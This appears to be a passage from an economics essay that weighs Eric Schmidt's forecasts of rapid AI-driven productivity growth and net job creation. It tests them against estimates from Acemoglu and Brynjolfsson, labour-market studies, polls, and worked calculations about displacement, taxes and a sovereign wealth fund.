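Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, is the best-known sceptic. In 2024 he estimated that AI would raise productivity by well under 1 percent in total over ten years. He has largely kept to that estimate, and his figure in June 2026 was about 0.55 percent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*). That figure is for total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. He expected companies to automate only about 5 percent of tasks profitably in the near term, and the economy to end up 1 to 1.5 percent larger.

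He reasons that automation adds little unless the machine is much cheaper or better than the person. A machine that does a $20 task for $19 saves only a dollar, however impressive it is. His two figures imply an average saving of roughly 11 percent on the tasks that companies automate (0.55 ÷ 5 = 0.11).

Even with much larger numbers, growth would fall short of Schmidt's 30 percent a year. If AI halved the cost of half of all work, total costs would fall by a quarter, and the same resources would produce a third more (1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33). Spread over ten years, that is 2.9 percent a year, which would be excellent by recent standards. To match a decade of 30 percent growth, the cost of everything would have to fall by 93 percent. However, Acemoglu's method leaves out entirely new products and services, and he agrees that AI would do far more good if it let people do things they couldn't do before.

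The estimate of 5 percent looks low now because AI has improved so much. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects that clients had paid for at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at first scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

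That is a 16-fold improvement in 13 months, which supports Schmidt's view of where office work is heading. But a freelance project comes with written instructions, so someone has already decided what to do, and deciding that is much of a glue person's job. A client who receives 100 pieces of work also has to find out which 41 are good enough.

AI also costs money to run. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *You just hired a million bad employees* that one executive estimated his company's spending on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, rose from $20,000 in December to $1 million in July. A company that spends 50 times as much on AI needs a lot of extra output to recover the cost. Acemoglu now says recent advances have made him more worried about near-term disruption, and he signed the July statement.

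### Why productivity responds slowly

Studies inside companies have found productivity gains, but well short of 30 percent a year. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson described one of the best studies at a March 2026 event, recorded in the Hoover Institution's *Productivity Gains And Labor Pains* (2026). A company gave its customer support staff an AI assistant in stages, so he and his colleagues could compare workers who had it with workers who did not have it yet. Productivity rose by about 14 percent within a few months. New and struggling workers gained 30 to 40 percent, while the most experienced gained almost nothing.

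Two gains of 14 percent every year would compound to 30 percent a year (1.14 × 1.14 = 1.30), but this kind of gain is hard to repeat. The assistant had learned from past conversations which answers worked, and it passed them on to everyone else. Once the weaker workers have caught up, it has nothing left to pass on. Further growth would have to come from AI that is better than the best employees or that handles the calls alone.

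Companies also take time to reorganise. At the same event, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, said that people were using Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about half of all occupations, up from a third of occupations a year earlier. That is fast growth, but an occupation can count even if most people in it never use Claude. LinkedIn's chief economist, Karin Kimbrough, said that large, rich companies were ahead and that most companies had not caught up.

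Electricity is the usual precedent. Factories began installing electric motors in the 1880s, but big productivity gains took another 30 to 40 years, Brynjolfsson said in *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?* (Krugman, 2025). At first, owners put one large motor where the steam engine had been. The gains came when a new generation of managers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of materials. Measured productivity can fall in the early years, because companies spend time on retraining and redesign that official statistics do not count as output.

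Computers followed a similar path. Brynjolfsson says American productivity growth rose to about 3 percent a year in the decade from 1995, as companies rebuilt their operations around business software and the internet. It then fell back to around 1.4 percent from about 2005 until he spoke in March 2025. He is one of the optimists, and has bet another economist, Robert Gordon, that growth in the 2020s will clearly beat the official projections, but he could win that bet with growth far below 30 percent a year.

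Schmidt seems to agree that reorganisation is the hard part. According to 东方财富网, he told Tangen that hardly any of the companies that hear his advice will change their culture enough to follow it. That is difficult to reconcile with productivity growth of 30 percent a year across a whole economy, unless new companies replace the old ones very quickly.

Physical work is a further obstacle. Suppose half of all working hours go to jobs such as nursing, building and cooking, where AI changes nothing, and output per hour in the other half grows by 30 percent a year. If people go on wanting the two kinds of output in the same proportions, then after ten years

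total output per hour = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 13.8) ≈ 1.86 times the starting level.

That is an average of 6.4 percent a year, and the total could never more than double, however productive the offices became. Capable robots would remove this limit, but Schmidt says they are not yet good enough to build his rockets. The office half also has a physical limit, because agents run on electricity. At TED, Schmidt said that filling the power shortage he had described to Congress would take about 90 nuclear power plants, and that the United States was building none.

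## Will the job losses do lasting harm?

Schmidt accepts that AI will destroy many jobs, but he expects the economy to create more than it loses. He bases this on falling birth rates and the money AI will make. Both arguments have some force, but neither shows that the people who lose their jobs will get the new ones. Most economists in a 2026 survey did not expect a net gain. Total employment has held up so far, and the damage has fallen mostly on people starting their careers.

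### Too many jobs and not enough people

In May 2023 Schmidt told chief executives in London that there would be "too many jobs and not enough people for at least the next 30 years", as Bove (2023) reports in *Society’s refusal to have enough babies is what will save it*. His argument has three steps, of which he left the last unsaid:

1. Rich countries have had too few children for too long, so they will run short of workers.
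2. AI will do the work that employers cannot find people for.
3. Anyone who loses a job to AI can therefore take one of the many vacancies.

The first step is fairly safe as a forecast of births, because most people who will be working in 2043 were already alive in 2023. But a shortage also depends on employers' demand for workers, which AI could reduce faster than ageing shrinks the workforce.

Japan shows how fast ageing can shrink the working-age population of a large, rich country. The number of people there aged 15 to 64 fell from about 87 million in 1995 to about 74 million in 2024, or roughly 0.6 percent a year. The American working-age population is changing by a fraction of a percent a year, and whether it grows or shrinks depends largely on immigration. Acemoglu, who is sceptical about productivity gains, has estimated that AI will displace about 10 percent of workers within a decade,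 or about 1 percent a year.

In a workforce of 160 million, roughly the size of America's, that would mean 16 million people losing their jobs in ten years. If the workforce shrank as fast as Japan's, ageing would offset about 9 million of those losses, but nearly 7 million people would still need newly created jobs. If the workforce stayed the same size, all 16 million would need them.

American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, and most of those people find other work. Acemoglu's estimate amounts to about one extra month of layoffs each year. Schmidt's guess about office staff could imply faster losses. If companies employing half of all workers cut a fifth of their staff within five years, 10 percent of jobs would disappear in half the time Acemoglu allows.

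Some evidence supports the second step. Bove cites a 2021 MIT study which found that ageing accounted for 35 percent of the adoption of robots and automation in different countries. The study also argued that Germany, South Korea and Japan, which were ageing fast and investing heavily in robots, had better labour-market results than the United States. So employers do automate when workers are scarce, but they also buy AI wherever it saves money, whether or not they are short of staff. Today's systems are best at work on a screen, while an ageing country mainly needs more nurses, carers and builders.

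This makes the third step the weakest. Schmidt's answer in 2022 was retraining, but that can take years, and the new job may be much worse. A typical American software developer earns nearly four times as much as a typical home care aide. If a developer becomes an aide, employment statistics show no net job loss, but she loses almost three-quarters of her income.

At TED in April 2025, Schmidt also argued that because birth rates are falling, younger people would have to become more productive "to support old people like me", according to Coconote. This is a good argument for wanting AI to raise output, but it does not show that displaced workers will find jobs. The extra output also has to reach retired people. Payroll taxes on wages pay for most of Social Security, the American state pension, so if AI moves income from wages to profits, the country could become richer while its pension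 system runs short of money.

The shortage is also hard to reconcile with the 30 percent annual productivity growth Schmidt cited in the same answer. Ten years of decline at Japan's pace would shrink a workforce by about 6 percent, and productivity growth at that rate would make up for the loss in under three months. A 30-year shortage of workers could occur alongside such growth only if demand for goods and services grew about as fast.

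### Where the money goes

Schmidt made his second argument in Saudi Arabia in October 2025, when he called predictions that AI would eliminate a billion jobs in ten years "almost certainly false". He said companies adopt AI to make more money, which creates wealth that progressive taxes (those that take a larger share of higher incomes) recycle through the economy. He concluded that "for every job loss, there's probably more than one job created", as Gamble reports in *Rise of AI will create more jobs than it destroys*.

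Companies adopt AI to make money, which they can do by selling more or by employing fewer people. Suppose a company replaces 100 workers, who each earn $100,000 a year, with AI that costs $2 million a year. Its profits rise by $8 million and its AI supplier receives $2 million, but the workers lose $10 million in wages. So far, the economy has no extra money to spend, because the money has only moved from workers to shareholders and an AI company. Rich shareholders also tend to spend a smaller share of what they receive than workers do.

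New jobs require a further step, such as the company cutting its prices, which leaves customers with money to spend elsewhere, or the 100 people finding work making something else that people want. This has usually happened after earlier inventions. Schmidt hinted at this better argument when he said that AI "increases capacity", but he then relied on profits and taxes.

Taxes would return only part of the money. The federal tax on American corporate profits is a flat 21 percent, so the government would collect at most $1.68 million of the extra $8 million. Personal income tax is progressive, but shareholders, including Schmidt with his large stake in Anthropic, owe nothing on a rise in the value of their shares until they sell.

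Schmidt said his argument applied "at least in economies with progressive taxation", so he recognised that it depends on the tax system. Timing is another difficulty. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, points out that employers may dismiss workers before AI companies make a taxable profit. He proposes taxing AI use, based on tokens and computing power, so revenue would rise as use grew.

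Whether the recycled money creates jobs depends on what people buy with it. A government that hires nurses creates jobs directly. A company that spends its profits on more AI mostly pays for chips and electricity, which support some jobs but perhaps far fewer than the company has cut. After earlier waves of automation, people moved to work that machines could not do. If Schmidt is right that AGI is coming, a company that needs more intellectual work could use machines for that too. His argument is therefore much stronger for the AI of 2025 than for the AI he predicts.

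### How long adjustment takes

Even if Schmidt is right about the total number of jobs, the people who lose theirs may not recover. The economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan studied long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs at struggling companies in the early 1980s. About six years later, they were still earning around 25 percent less than they would have otherwise. Most had found work again, so counting jobs would not have revealed most of the harm.

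Schmidt's old example of the loom has the same problem. The power loom made cloth cheap and eventually left most people better off, but many English handloom weavers spent the rest of their working lives in poverty.

AI may also leave less time to adjust. Korinek warned in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) that societies may have only a few years to get used to AI, whereas they had decades with steam, electricity and computers. A slow change can happen mostly as older workers retire and younger ones choose other careers. In a fast change, people in their forties have to start new careers, and several occupations may shed workers at once.

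### What Schmidt concedes

In March 2026 Schmidt said that AI was affecting jobs in software and in "certain customer service industries, not across the board", according to The Singju Post. He also said that "low skilled labor of any kind gets swept up", probably meaning manual labour, since he was comparing the skilled assembly of rockets with simpler work that robots could do. This is a problem for his argument about birth rates, because some of the vacancies that ageing creates are for low-skilled manual work. If robots fill those, displaced office workers will have fewer jobs to move into.

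Two months later he spoke to about 10,000 graduates of the University of Arizona, and many of them booed when he said AI would touch every profession. He replied that he understood their fear "that the machines are coming, that the jobs are evaporating" (Hollingsworth and Gecker, 2026, *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026*). He called the fear rational but told them they could shape how AI develops. Students had other objections to Schmidt as a speaker, so the boos are an imperfect measure of opinion about AI. But graduates in Florida and Tennessee booed other speakers who praised it.

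Fore reports that Schmidt also told the graduates that when someone offers you a seat on a rocket ship, "you do not ask which seat". The advice applies only if someone offers them a seat, and employers in the occupations most exposed to AI have been hiring fewer people their age. One Arizona graduate, Olivia Malone, said that the university had discouraged students from using AI and penalised them for it, then invited a champion of AI to address them.

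On 13 July 2026, Schmidt was among more than 200 signatories of "We Must Act Now", the economists' statement comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution. It warned of "large-scale job displacement", promised "major gains in living standards", and called for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI towards complementing people. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) noted that the organisers won broad support by keeping the statement short and vague. Within days the statement had almost 2,000 signatures.

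John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He said he was glad nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. Acemoglu replied that the industry's focus on AGI was in effect a plan to displace people from meaningful work, so changing its direction had to come first.

Schmidt's views on government have changed more than his forecast about jobs, and he used to sound more like Cochrane. Hetzner (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*, reports Schmidt arguing in May 2023 that governments lacked the expertise to regulate AI and should leave it to the industry. "There's no one in the government who could get it right," he said at the time, according to Futurism.

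In November 2026, after an election campaign in which many voters were hostile to AI, Schmidt blamed the industry's messaging: "Our industry does a terrible job of marketing our benefits." Eric Hal Schwartz quoted the remark in TechRadar's *Google's former CEO thinks AI has a marketing problem* and answered that millions of people have used AI and can appreciate its benefits while still disliking its effects.

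The polls mostly support Schwartz. In a Pew Research Center survey reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Among adults under 30 the figure was 55 percent, mainly because they feared for jobs. A Gallup poll cited by Hollingsworth and Gecker found that about half of people aged 14 to 29 used AI every day or every week, but their anger about it had grown in the past year. Better marketing is unlikely to reassure people who know the product and worry about their income. Schmidt contributed to the negative marketing himself when he said that most programmers would be replaced within a year.

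These concessions qualify his forecast without contradicting it. An economy can lose 16 million jobs and gain 17 million, and he had already said in October 2025 that there was "no question there's job losses". But they make the forecast harder to believe. He now expects losses among programmers, customer service staff, office coordinators and low-skilled workers, and he has said much less about where the new jobs will be. In October 2026 he said a company would still need great inventors, great salespeople, some great leaders and people to talk to the government. Those jobs already exist, and most companies need few of them. He has also given no date or number for the net gain, so it is hard to say what would prove him wrong.

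### What economists expect

In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton and Obama on the economy, lists Schmidt among those who think AI will add jobs overall, as earlier technologies did. Sperling also lists the consultancy McKinsey and Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs. He contrasts this view with the fear that AI will push people to the margins of the workforce.

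Only three of 16 leading economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal* in June 2026 shared Schmidt's view that AI will create more jobs than it eliminates. Eight expected no net change and five expected a net loss, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Sixteen people are too few to represent the profession, but their disagreement shows that net job creation is not the settled view. The survey also offers little support for predictions of mass unemployment, since 11 of the 16 expected no net loss.

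The employment data are closest to the view of the eight. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found no widespread displacement in their payroll study, despite the 19 percent shortfall among young workers in the most exposed occupations. Both findings can be true because the affected group is small. If those young workers made up 3 percent of the workforce, their 19 percent shortfall would equal less than 0.6 percent of all jobs, which is easy to miss in national figures.

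Hollingsworth and Gecker reported in May 2026 that unemployment among American college graduates aged 22 to 27 had reached its highest level in a dozen years. AI is only one possible cause, but the harm may last whatever the cause. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadian men who left college in a recession started on about 9 percent less pay and took around ten years to catch up. They caught up because the recessions ended and employers started hiring again. If AI permanently takes over the work that beginners used to learn from, today's graduates may not have the same chance to catch up.

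### What he would do about it

Before July 2026, Schmidt's proposals mostly concerned skills. His plan to teach every first-year student to use AI would help people like Sami Wargo, a new graduate of Marquette University. Most of her classes had banned AI, but many of the about 30 jobs she had applied for required applicants to "collaborate with AI". The course would not create vacancies, though, and if every graduate took it, none would gain an advantage over the others.

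He also wants the United States to admit more highly skilled immigrants and give green cards to foreign scientists who earn doctorates there. He argues mainly that this would help the country compete with China. If he expected a 30-year shortage of workers of every kind, he would have an equally good reason to admit carers and builders.

He told employers in October 2026 that they had "better figure out a way to legally and humanely transition" the staff they no longer need, or "retire them out". He did not say who should pay for this or what companies would owe the people they dismiss.

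Schmidt's most ambitious ideas appeared in a July 2026 *New York Times* essay written with Selina Xu, a China and technology analyst at his family office. They warned that AI could disrupt the labour market and increase social tensions if its benefits stayed with a few technology companies, according to the Santa Barbara Independent. They wanted the government to treat AI as a public project, as it had treated space exploration through NASA, and to subsidise AI tools that serve the public, such as help with using government services. They also proposed sharing some of the industry's profits with citizens, perhaps through a sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund (summarised in Chief Organizer's *A Tech Turncoat on AI Boom*, 2026). The essay described Chinese court rulings that employers may not dismiss workers just to replace them with AI, but Schmidt does not appear to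 have proposed such a rule for the United States.

The fund is a change from October 2025, when he relied on taxes to spread the gains. It also brings him closer to universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, since a fund that paid every citizen a dividend would be a small version of that. He had mocked the idea at TED, teasing his interviewer as a "tech liberal" who must favour it. The idea has support from both left and right. Prospect reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to redistribute AI wealth, and that President Trump said in June 2026 that he would talk to AI executives about "giving back something to the public".

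Such a fund would have to be enormous to replace lost wages. A 10 percent government stake in Anthropic would be worth $150 billion at the company's initial trading value of $1.5 trillion. Paying out 4 percent of that each year would provide $6 billion, or about $18 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. To pay everyone $1,000 a year, the fund would need about $8.5 trillion. Acemoglu's estimate implies that about 1.6 million people a year would lose their jobs to AI. If the government divided the $6 billion among only them, each would receive $3,750.
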